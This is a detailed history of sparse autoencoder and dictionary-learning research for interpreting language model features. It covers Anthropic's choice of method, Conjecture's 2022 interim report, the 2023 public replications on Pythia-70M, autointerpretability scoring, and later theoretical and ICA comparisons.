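The team could use dictionary learning without changing the model. The researchers first tried it on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, because they expected these to be easier than language models. Many of the features corresponded to a particular way of drawing one digit and raised the score of the correct digit. But the team could not tell whether it had found the network's own features or just groups of similar images. To reconstruct the activations accurately, it needed either nearly as many features as there were images or many active features per image. The problem proved harder than expected, and the team moved on to language models.

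Anthropic's team also had to choose an algorithm. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team was still using a classical method for its experiments. Like Olshausen and Field's algorithm, this method alternated between finding the feature strengths and updating the dictionary.

The team used this method to look for a way to choose the number of features. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may make the feature strengths sparser, so they take less. On artificial data with a known number of features, the best balance between total information and reconstruction error came when the dictionary had exactly that number. The researchers hoped to see the same pattern in real activations, which would suggest that the features were real. By October they had not found compelling signs of it.

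Bricken and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning classical methods. One is that these methods had "significant issues with overfitting", though they do not elaborate. Another is that they believed describing the features of a model trained on varied text would take a very large dataset, and classical methods would process it slowly because they optimise each vector separately.

The third reason is that a classical solver might find features that the language model itself cannot use. The solver can work through many steps to separate features that overlap heavily, but the next part of the language model has no such solver. Features that the model cannot use would describe the data without helping to explain the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has about the same power as an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly detect the same features as the encoder.

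Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab later tested how much these objections apply to KSVD, a classical algorithm from 2006. KSVD also alternates between strengths and dictionary, but the standard version updates the directions one at a time, with a computationally intensive matrix calculation for each. The Stanford team estimated that the standard version would take over 30 days to produce a dictionary good enough to interpret a language model's activations, while the team's own version, DB-KSVD, took eight minutes.

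DB-KSVD was competitive with sparse autoencoders on all six metrics of SAEBench, a benchmark for such methods. The metrics cover how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, separates related concepts and finds concepts chosen in advance, and how easily a short phrase can describe its features. The researchers suggest that two such different methods may perform alike because both are close to the limit of what the problem allows.

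These results weaken the objection about scale but do not remove it. The Stanford team worked with millions of vectors, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than Anthropic's 8 billion. The speed also came from changes to the algorithm that Anthropic did not have in 2023, so its choice was reasonable at the time. The good scores suggest that classical methods can avoid overfitting. They are weaker evidence that the language model can read the features, because a direction can be easy to describe and help reconstruct the activations even if the model never uses it.

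### Trenton Bricken and the turn to sparse autoencoders

Trenton Bricken wrote Anthropic's first implementation of a sparse autoencoder and argued for using it, according to the author statement in *Towards Monosemanticity*. He came to the subject from neuroscience. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he published a 2021 paper relating the attention mechanism in transformers to a model of memory in the brain. Sparsity in the brain then inspired him to study sparse activity in artificial networks.

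During that work, Bricken met Tristan Hume of Anthropic by chance at a conference, as he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Anthropic was working on SoLU, which also made neural activity sparser, and Bricken sent Hume drafts of his paper. This led to a residency at Anthropic under Hume and then a permanent job.

In the same period, Bricken became a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where he worked with Bruno Olshausen on sparse coding. They also studied vector symbolic architectures, a way of computing with long vectors in which adding vectors, or superposing them, is a basic operation. Bricken lists a talk at the centre in May 2022 and a 2023 paper with Olshausen, *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. He therefore knew about dictionary learning from one of its developers and about the problem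 of interpreting neurons from Hume.

He seems to have joined Anthropic in late 2022 or early 2023. In the 2024 interview with Patel, he agreed that he had been there for a year and a half and said that the work on *Toy Models* came before his arrival. The interpretability team had five people when he joined. By his account, the team had plenty of ideas, and he mainly added fast and careful experimentation.

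Hume, rather than Bricken, led an early version of the project and then handed it over to Tom Henighan, while Shan Carter managed the team. The author statement gives no date for the handover. Hume, Henighan and Bricken all signed the May 2023 note on dictionary learning, and several of their colleagues also experimented with sparse autoencoders and classical methods on small problems.

By the time of that note, the team had spent several months on loosely organised experiments with real models and had decided that superposition needed a more systematic effort. It was concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large investigation. The researchers were prepared for the investigation to fail, and thought it might leave them with strong evidence against the approach.

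They had not yet settled on sparse autoencoders. In a separate note in the same update, Henighan and Olah explained that their worries about classical dictionary learning were all reasons to favor the kind of autoencoder that Conjecture had used. But Anthropic had found autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to training settings than the classical methods. Henighan and Olah wanted a method that combined the advantages of both. Since the team had already trained some sparse autoencoders, Bricken had probably written his implementation by then.

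Anthropic's next update, *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), covers toy models of memorisation and attention and lists features that would matter for safety, but it reports nothing on dictionary learning, so it does not help narrow the date. On 4 October, the team published features from 90 dictionaries that it had trained with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic therefore committed to the method between May and the start of October 2023, most likely well before October, given how much training and analysis the paper required. The May update, which appeared about five months after Conjecture's report, cites that report and acknowledges comments from its authors.

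## The Conjecture interim report of December 2022

Three months after *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture published a test of its second remedy, dictionary learning. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a method's results can't be checked against them directly. The team therefore began with artificial data whose features they had chosen. A plain sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty found those features almost perfectly. On a small language model, the same method gave results the team could not interpret with any confidence. They posted both findings as an interim report so that other researchers could start using the method.

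### Artificial activations with known features

The team drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. They then built artificial activation vectors by adding up a few of these directions, five on average, each scaled by a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, typically differs from 0 by about 1/√256, or 0.06.

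Some properties of text are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. The team imitated this by making some features more common than others and correlating the features' probabilities. The correlation was limited because, as Sharkey confirmed to a reader, each feature switched on or off independently of the rest once the probabilities were set.

Readers pointed out other differences from real networks. The artificial data had two features per dimension, which is mild superposition, and Sharkey agreed that real features probably interfere more strongly. He also said there was no principled reason for giving all the artificial features the same range of strengths. One reader would have preferred features that a toy network had learned to pack into superposition. Sharkey replied that such a network places its features roughly as far apart as possible, and that random directions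 in 256 dimensions are spaced in much the same way. The data did have many features for a toy experiment, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) puts the typical number below ten.

### The autoencoder and the recovery score

The team's autoencoder has the generic form, but without an offset in the decoder. It turns an activation vector x into strengths cⱼ and a reconstruction x̂, and training minimises

L = (1/h) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J) Σⱼ |cⱼ|

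Here h is the number of dimensions in x, J is the number of dictionary entries, and α is the L1 coefficient. The encoder and the dictionary have separate weights. The team divided the error by h and the penalty by J, so both terms of the loss are averages.

To measure recovery, they introduced the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g maxⱼ cos(Dⱼ, F_g)

F_g is one of the G true features and Dⱼ is one of the learned directions. For each true feature, the formula takes the cosine with the closest learned direction, and averages these cosines over all the true features. The order of the learned directions doesn't affect the score, and the two sets can differ in size. A perfect dictionary scores 1. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19 on these data, because the closest of them to each true feature would be partly aligned with it by chance.

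Because MMCS is an average, a score of 0.6 could mean that every feature has a mediocre match, or that half have perfect matches and the other half have matches of 0.2. MMCS also does not penalize duplicate or meaningless entries, as the team acknowledged. It measures only the dictionary, so it cannot show whether the encoder activates each entry on the right inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that dictionary match and correct activation can diverge widely through ordinary training.

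### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 dictionary entries, the autoencoder recovered the true directions when the coefficient α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Smaller values left too many units active, and larger values left too few.

The result slightly surprised the team, and the other researchers they had talked to had not taken it for granted either. The loss does not refer to the true directions, so the autoencoder might have reconstructed the data well with different ones. The team cited two earlier results that made the outcome less mysterious. The first was a textbook proof that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations of features. The second was a 2022 result by Whittington and colleagues, who showed that autoencoders recover true features under constraints that include sparsity and non-negativity.

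Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the size of the true one, and MMCS fell only slowly beyond that. This matters for real models, where the number of features is unknown, because a researcher can choose a dictionary that is too large and still find the right directions.

Larger dictionaries did need a larger α, which meant that the team had to search over both settings together. Much of this complication came from their own loss function. Multiplying the whole loss by h gives

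‖x − x̂‖² + (αh/J) Σⱼ |cⱼ|

so the effective weight of the penalty is αh/J. Making the dictionary eight times larger cuts that weight to an eighth, and α must rise eightfold to restore it. A reader noticed that the point where the penalty became too strong followed a clean power law, and asked whether the loss was being scaled by the number of dimensions. Sharkey confirmed that the penalty was an average and defended this as a practical choice. A year or so later he called it "pretty silly". If the number of true features stays the same, a larger dictionary needs more pressure towards sparsity, and dividing by J gives it less. As he remembered it, Logan Smith found the problem while working on the Cunningham team's paper.

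### Choosing the settings without knowing the answer

A real model has no known features to compare with, so the team looked for other signs of good settings and found three in the artificial data.

The first was dead neurons, which the team defined as hidden units that had stayed at zero for the last 500 batches of 256 vectors. Dead neurons almost never appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the number of true features. They began to appear when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. When the dictionary had 512 entries, matching the number of true features, the largest penalty coefficient without dead neurons was 0.177, well inside the range where recovery was best.

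The team also found signs of good recovery in the loss. Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide, because it can be low when the penalty is too weak for the autoencoder to find the true features. But as α increased, the error stayed nearly flat over a range of values, then rose abruptly. The L1 term had a similar flat range before it fell to zero, when no units activated. Recovery was good where the two ranges overlapped. The team combined both terms into a single score but soon dropped it. In the discussion of *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, Sharkey explained that the score made full and partial recovery hard to tell apart.

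Finally, the team compared dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that two dictionaries that had both found the true features should agree, even if one had spare entries, while incorrect dictionaries could differ in many ways. For example, a dictionary that was too small might contain blends of features that a larger one would not share. The team therefore computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, and expected it to peak at the true size.

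They reported that the artificial data showed this pattern, but a later reader said the plot showed the highest agreement at a dictionary only half the true size. He suggested that small dictionaries learn the most common true features instead of blends. Small dictionaries would then agree with larger ones while still missing many features, so high agreement would not show that a dictionary was large enough.

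### A six-layer language model

The team then trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions and each MLP had 1,024 neurons. The team applied autoencoders to the MLP activations of every layer, and the largest dictionary had 102,400 entries. All three signs were inconclusive.

None of the dictionaries had dead neurons, even the largest. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 entries and was flat around 32,000, but it had no clear peak. The drop may be weak evidence about features, because the layer also has 1,024 neurons, and a dictionary with fewer entries than the layer has neurons cannot reproduce every vector.

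The agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so dictionaries of different sizes had learned largely different directions. Even 0.4 is hard to judge, because the score expected by chance depends on the dimension of the data, and the report is inconsistent about which data it used. It describes them as MLP activations but gives the stored data as about 15 million residual stream vectors of length 256. A dictionary of 102,400 random directions would score about 0.14 on 1,024-dimensional MLP activations, a third of the observed value, and about 0.27 on the residual stream vectors, two thirds of it.

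Taken at face value, the absence of dead neurons suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features, or over 400 for each dimension of its residual stream. The team called the evidence very weak and told readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt". They did not find the number absurd, since the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 tokens, but they thought noise in the data might be keeping the neurons active.

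The loss function is another reason for doubt. With 102,400 entries, the same α gives an effective penalty only a hundredth as strong as with 1,024, and a weak penalty leaves few units dead. The team also varied α, so this may be only part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues object more generally that a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions, but that this does not show they are the model's own features.

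Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific figure, because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*, addressed this problem using a much smaller model. Another reader proposed testing the method on data that clearly contain few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it would report features that were not there. Sharkey said he would be curious to see the results.

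If the estimate was roughly right, the method would be very expensive to scale. The team thought extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. They still expected to make progress on small models, which they considered scientifically useful. For frontier models, however, they were increasingly attracted to building networks without superposition, an approach that Anthropic's team later turned away from.

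### Noise instead of a penalty

An appendix compared the L1 penalty with another way to obtain sparse activity, which is to train a denoising autoencoder. This network receives an input with added random noise and learns to output the clean version. A hidden unit that responds to the noise makes the output worse, so training can favour units that stay off unless the evidence for a feature is strong. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2022, probably in an early version of *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, that such networks learn sparse features.

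Conjecture found that denoising autoencoders also recovered the true features. The team tested this with 512 equally common, uncorrelated features and a dictionary of the right size. They had hoped that a little noise would widen the range of workable L1 coefficients, but it barely changed the range. The right amount of noise was also harder to find than the right L1 coefficient, and recovery was usually very slightly worse. The team went on using the L1 penalty without noise.

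### How the penalty shrinks a feature

Sharkey also came to see shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make strengths too small, as a problem. A reader who had thought L1 was exactly the right penalty changed his mind after working through an example. Suppose the autoencoder has a single feature with true strength 2 and reports x. If the loss is

(2 − x)² + x

its slope is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The best answer under this loss is therefore wrong by a quarter.

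A penalty of weight λ subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from the strength of every isolated feature, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their strength and those weaker than λ/2 disappear. In Conjecture's artificial data, α = 0.3 corresponds to λ = 0.15 for a dictionary of 512. A feature of average strength, 0.5, would then be reduced to 0.425. MMCS could not detect this shrinkage because it compares only the directions of features.

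Sharkey had learned in private correspondence that researchers had observed the effect in practice. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties in statistics.

### When sparse autoencoders recover the true features

The interim report demonstrated recovery on one kind of artificial data. Since 2025, researchers have tried to work out when it should be expected.

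*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified autoencoder, with no L1 penalty or offsets and with shared encoder and decoder weights, recovers the true features under two conditions. The features must be so sparse that two are almost never active together, and no two of their directions may be less than 90 degrees apart. The theorem does not explain Conjecture's success, because Conjecture's data met neither condition. If an average of five features are active independently, only about 4% of vectors contain fewer than two active features, and about half of all pairs of random directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The second condition also excludes strong superposition, because a space of n dimensions has room for at most 2n directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart.

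When several features are active, the autoencoder can get their strengths badly wrong even with the right dictionary. Cui and colleagues give an example with three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. If the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Equal amounts of the three arrows cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 describe the same point, and an ideal sparse solver would return those. The autoencoder's single-step encoder misses the second feature as well.

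In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allowed the encoder and decoder to have separate weights, as Conjecture did. They showed that, for extremely sparse features, the loss is close to its minimum exactly when the autoencoder correctly reconstructs each feature when that feature appears alone. But a dictionary made of the original neurons and their negatives also meets this condition, so a low loss does not guarantee that the autoencoder has recovered the features.

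Tang and colleagues also showed that training can get stuck with one hidden unit responding to two features and another unit dead, because no small change to the weights improves the result. They suggested that this could explain why neurons die and why resetting them during training helps. Their analysis does not establish how often training reaches the best solution. Chen and colleagues proved that a training algorithm recovers every feature if the data follow a statistical model they define. However, their algorithm controls how often each unit fires by adjusting its bias, so the proof does not cover Conjecture's L1 method.

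Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran an experiment similar to Conjecture's but got a very different result. The experiment placed 256 random features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average, and trained 200 autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty. In most runs, some features could occur only together with a particular other feature. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no autoencoder recovered the full dictionary. Depending on the settings, the cosine similarity between the typical feature and its closest match was between 0.47 and 0.73, and the share of active units was 10 to 28 times too high. Removing the dependence between features did not help. Doubling the training for the best setting with 256 entries raised the typical cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

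Stronger interference may account for some of the difference. By a rough calculation, the active features in Plascencia's data make an inactive one appear about 36% as strong as a typical active feature, compared with 16% in Conjecture's data. Plascencia's penalties were also weaker. Plascencia minimised ½‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|cⱼ|, with λ no larger than 0.01. In this form, Conjecture's workable range of λ for 512 entries is 0.0075 to 0.075. Since Plascencia's features were three times as strong on average, the equivalent range for them would be about 0.02 to 0.2, which is above all the values tested. Conjecture had already found that too weak a penalty can give good reconstructions but the wrong features. But a stronger penalty might not have helped Plascencia, because recovery worsened when λ rose from 0.003 to 0.01.

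Even when training works perfectly, a sparse autoencoder can fail to recover features that depend on one another. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, kept the L1 penalty and asked which dictionaries could be optimal. A dictionary of independent sparse features can be optimal, which agrees with Conjecture's result. But an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. For example, a small dictionary may have one entry for all base64 text, while a larger one has separate entries for its digits and letters and none for base64 as a whole. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a related failure in toy models, where an autoencoder limited to too few active features at once reconstructs the data better by mixing correlated features than by finding the correct ones.

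Dorrell also showed that widening the dictionary refines its categories until every separate direction in the data has its own entry. This undermines two of Conjecture's three signs, dead neurons and agreement between dictionaries, which can reveal the number of features only if extra entries stop being useful once the dictionary has found them all. If larger dictionaries can always split features further, they may have no dead neurons and may disagree with smaller ones, whatever their size. Conjecture saw both results in its language model, so they could reflect this splitting as well as the short training that Sharkey suspected.

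## Public replications and the Cunningham et al. paper, April to September 2023

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had little time to work on sparse autoencoders after their interim report. In January and February 2023 they repeated the language-model experiment on a much smaller transformer, and on 30 April they posted the results as ten slides. Researchers outside Conjecture then rebuilt the experiments with public code, applied them to a public model and found a way to score the features automatically. In September, four of them published a paper with Sharkey.

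### The April update

The new transformer had six layers, like the old one, but its residual stream had 16 dimensions instead of 256, and each MLP had 64 neurons. The team also made the artificial data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two.

This time the plots for the language model looked much more like those for the artificial data. The team very tentatively estimated that the third MLP layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. After labelling a subset, they estimated that about 600 were easy to label. They now suspected that the earlier plots had differed because the autoencoders had been severely undertrained.

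The slides list labels for a random sample of 31 features. Some are precise, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", or the 9 in years that begin with 19. The team marked six features as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and a few other labels combine things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

Sharkey and colleagues ended by listing five next steps: trying larger models, checking that the features were more monosemantic than neurons or random directions, automating the labelling, editing single features and tracing circuits. Cunningham et al. did some version of all five in their September paper.

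### The replicators and their supervisor

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith (listed in some papers as Logan Riggs or Logan Smith) posted *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* on 2 June. They had reproduced Conjecture's experiments on artificial data. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they released their own. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné, who had found a faster way to start the training, supplied some of the code for generating the data. Cunningham and Riggs Smith also mentioned replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

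The project ran in a thread on EleutherAI's Discord server that anyone could join. The core team's other two members were Robert Huben, who wrote a public explanation of the interim report, and Aidan Ewart of the Bristol AI Safety Centre. The team were volunteers only in a loose sense, because most of them had outside support. Cunningham spent the summer in the MATS programme, then called SERI MATS, the Long Term Future Fund supported Riggs Smith, and Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI computing power for the project, and OpenAI donated credits for its models.

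Sharkey had left Conjecture by the time of the first replication. MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a page about two of the programme's mentors, lists him as a cofounder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. His part in the project grew over the summer. He commented on the group's work in June, Cunningham thanked him for his work on it in July, and he was the last author of the September paper. He later described the work as "a project which I supervised". He was probably Cunningham's mentor at MATS, although the paper's acknowledgements thank only the programme.

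### Two kinds of feature

On 16 June, Cunningham and Riggs Smith moved on to a language model in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. They trained a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP for about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. The model was weak, with a loss of 5.13, which is equivalent on average to choosing between about 169 equally likely tokens.

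Conjecture had used the agreement between dictionaries of different sizes as a sign that they had found true features. Cunningham and Riggs Smith looked at each feature's cosine similarity to its closest match in a larger dictionary, instead of the average, and found two groups. Some features had an almost identical match, with a similarity near 1. Most of the rest scored between about 0.25 and 0.4, which is what random directions would give.

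Huben examined the low-scoring group in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, posted on 22 June. He compared six dictionaries, from 256 to 8,192 entries, trained on the same MLP layer with the same penalty. The distribution of scores below 0.5 was almost the same as for dictionaries of random vectors. He suggested these features might be dead neurons, attempts to fit noise, or meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed, but he could not tell which.

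More than 90% of the features in the smallest dictionary had a close counterpart in a larger one, compared with less than 25% in the dictionary of 4,096. The number of matched features still rose with dictionary size, but more slowly than the number of unmatched ones. An average doesn't show this pattern, so Conjecture's first language model could have had a minority of stable features despite its low agreement.

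Conjecture had divided the L1 penalty by dictionary size, and the June work also dropped this step. Huben showed with a diagram that the division caused the diagonal lines in Conjecture's plots. Without it, the same L1 coefficient worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes.

More training raised the agreement between dictionaries, but so slowly that Cunningham and Riggs Smith doubted it would ever be complete. They were also surprised by how widely each feature spread across the neurons, since the activation function can filter out interference more easily when a feature uses few neurons. They measured the effective number of neurons per feature, which is 1 if a feature uses a single neuron and 128 if it uses all of them equally. The stable features averaged about 85, slightly more than the 82 for a random direction.

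### Features in a public model

Riggs Smith next worked on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters from EleutherAI's family of research models. In *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, posted on 5 July, he decomposed the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer. He studied one feature in detail, which responded to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

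The strongest activations all fitted this description. Because strong activations alone can mislead, Riggs Smith also sampled examples from the whole range. Nearly all were LaTeX, apart from a very weak activation on the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". He then placed every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, before the phrase "for all $". Only 97 lowered the activation, and those that lowered it most were related to money.

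This feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred, depending on the threshold, so the autoencoder had not just copied a monosemantic neuron. The feature was also much more concentrated than those of the tiny June model, which spread over most of their layer.

Riggs Smith acknowledged that he might have cherry-picked the example. He spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features with the best agreement between dictionaries, and those with lower agreement tended to look more polysemantic to him. The total of 600 must therefore be based mainly on agreement, not inspection. Most of the features with very low agreement were dead, which supports the first of Huben's explanations. But after training on more data, Riggs Smith also found meaningful features that only one dictionary had learned, so low agreement did not prove that a feature was spurious.

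The effects on the model's output were less clear. Removing the dollar feature raised some predictions for LaTeX tokens and lowered others. Riggs Smith also used the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the feature promotes. It gave no meaningful results for the dollar feature or for the ten features with the best agreement.

Both tests worked better in the residual stream. Later in July, Riggs Smith reported more than 3,000 features there in *Really strong features found in residual stream*. Most responded to single words or pairs such as "not" and "'t", but others responded to German text, Stack Exchange formatting, titles with capitalised words, or surnames. Removing the title feature lowered the log-probability of "Of" in a title by 4, making the word about 55 times less likely. The surname feature promoted "Jr", "Sr" and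 common endings such as "worth". He wrote the post quickly and had not yet compared the features with any baseline.

### Scoring a feature automatically

A fair comparison would need scores for hundreds of features from every method. OpenAI had published a suitable procedure on 9 May, about three weeks before the first replication, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The procedure used GPT-4 to write a short description of a neuron, then measured how well a model could predict the neuron's activity from the description. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders devised the way to score them.

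Cunningham's team applied the procedure to directions as well as neurons. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 web pages and recorded how active each feature was on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the feature's 20 most active fragments, with these numbers, and it proposed an explanation such as "legal terms and court case references". They then gave GPT-3.5 only the explanation and ten new fragments, five highly active and five random, and it estimated the activity on every token. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. The score is 1 if the estimates match perfectly up to a change of scale, and about 0 if the explanation is useless.

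The team used GPT-3.5 for the estimates because the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4. They calculated each score from only 640 tokens. A random sample that small would rarely include a feature's strongest activations, so the team mixed random fragments with ones on which the feature was highly active.

Scores tend to be low even for neurons in well-studied models. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

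The score also measures only whether a description fits the text that activates a feature, not whether it explains what the feature does to the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations on both points and found that even those with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) adds a problem specific to the new method. If an autoencoder can find describable features in an untrained network, a good description is weak evidence that training produced the feature.

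Cunningham published the first scores on 17 July in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*. On one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the autoencoder's features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis or independent component analysis. About the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, but the remaining 2,000 or so were no more interpretable than neurons.

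The score could be crude. For example, one feature responded to the symbols for pounds, euros and dollars, but GPT-4 described it as responding only to the dollar sign, and that explanation scored 0.38.

In the residual stream, the features' average score was no higher than that of the stream's own coordinates, which most researchers expected to have no special meaning. Yet the features had higher scores when Cunningham evaluated the active fragments or the random ones separately. He traced the contradiction to the way the score combines the two. Some coordinates stay high for an entire fragment, for example in a passage full of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values" can then score well on the combined set by identifying the right fragments, without explaining any variation inside them.

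This effect can be large. Suppose that true activations alternate between 8 and 10 in the active fragments and between 0 and 2 in the random ones. Estimating 9 for every token in the active fragments and 1 for every token in the random ones gives a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, even though the estimates don't distinguish the tokens that matter within a fragment from those that don't.

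### The September paper's autoencoder

Cunningham and colleagues extended the comparison to every layer of Pythia-70M and added tests of what the features do. They worked mainly on the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M, whereas Anthropic's team chose an MLP layer. Their autoencoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The loss has the generic form, with α as the weight of the L1 penalty. Each row of the encoder matrix M is a feature direction. The decoder has no offset and uses the transpose of M, so the same directions detect features and rebuild the vector. The team gave three reasons for tying the weights this way. They expected the encoder and decoder directions to be nearly the same anyway, tying the weights halved the memory, and having one direction per feature left no doubt about which to interpret.

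Tied weights make interference harder to avoid. Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.3 and only the first is active, with strength 1. The second unit then receives an input of 0.3 and needs an offset of −0.3 to stay off. That offset also lowers the second unit's output by 0.3 whenever its own feature is active. An encoder with separate weights could read the second feature along a direction perpendicular to the first, and would not need the offset. The team saw no loss of performance from tied weights on the residual stream, but saw some loss on MLP activations.

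Training used 5 to 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and a typical run took less than an hour on one graphics card. As the team raised the sparsity penalty α, the features became sparser and the reconstruction worse. The trade-off was smooth and had no obvious best point, though Conjecture had hoped to identify the right penalty from the loss. The team took the smooth trade-off as some evidence against a single correct way to decompose the activations.

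Dictionaries trained on the residual stream could have at least four times as many entries as the stream had dimensions before features began to die. In the middle and later MLP layers, so many features died that a dictionary with twice as many entries as the layer had neurons could have fewer live features than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder weights kept more features alive, but the team did not find a reliable way to learn overcomplete MLP dictionaries.

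### Scores against neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA

For the main comparison, the team scored 150 features from each method in each layer's residual stream, using a dictionary with twice as many entries as the stream has dimensions. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage then shrank. They were about level with ICA in layer 4 (the fifth of six, numbered from zero) and barely better than the baselines in the last layer.

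Cunningham and colleagues suggested that either the method or the score might work less well in later layers. Later features can depend on more complicated patterns, and some are easiest to explain by the tokens they promote, which the scoring procedure did not give to GPT-4. The closing-parenthesis feature they found in the last layer supports the second explanation, but one example does not show how common such features are.

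Even in the first layers, individual features had modest scores. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which is in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The best two concerned the number 5 and words that begin with "w". The worst was vaguely described as "actions performed by a subject or object", and predictions based on that description were slightly worse than none.

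The team checked whether the comparison might be unfair in several ways. Every method scored much lower on random fragments alone, but the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the others, especially in early layers. The autoencoder also has an advantage because its negative offsets set weak activations to zero, while a PCA direction is active for half of all possible vectors. Keeping only the strongest PCA and ICA components for each vector, to match the number of active features in a dictionary, closed only a small part of the gap.

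In Cunningham's July post, the coordinates of the residual stream were clearly more interpretable than random directions, but the September paper found no such difference. After the July post, the team began replacing negative activations with zeros for both baselines, which may account for part of the change.

Dictionaries with half as many features as dimensions also had high scores. The higher scores alone are therefore not evidence of superposition, since a few features that don't line up with the coordinate axes could also produce them. The case for larger dictionaries was that they reconstructed the activations more accurately while their features stayed about as interpretable.

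### The ICA baseline

ICA was the strongest alternative, so how well it was implemented matters. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. It then searches for directions along which the values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. A sum of many small, independent influences tends towards a bell curve, but a rare feature is near zero almost all the time and occasionally large. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of such heavy tails, is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for a feature that is on for one token in a hundred and off otherwise. In the 2023 experiments, features with heavier tails tended to have slightly higher autointerpretability scores.

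The team ran a standard ICA program on about four million residual stream vectors, using a CPU because they had not found a working GPU version. In a comment on *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, the post that announced the paper, Cunningham said the autoencoders had received 10 to 50 times as much data. He was unsure whether more data would have helped ICA, since it cannot return more directions than there are dimensions and so has none left for rare features.

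The ICA program may have been a bigger handicap. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran standard ICA on a million activation vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, and it met its stopping rule in only 2 of the 12 layers. A few very long vectors made the calculation unstable, and a few components that never settled could cause a whole layer to be rejected. Liu and Han scaled every vector to the same length and accepted a result once 95% of the components had settled, which raised the number of successful layers to 10.

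They then tried to label 150 random components from GPT-2 Small and two newer models. They found usable labels for 142 and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. A second annotator wrote new sentences to test each of the 127 labels and fully supported 121. ICA was also competitive with public sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts from a small number of features.

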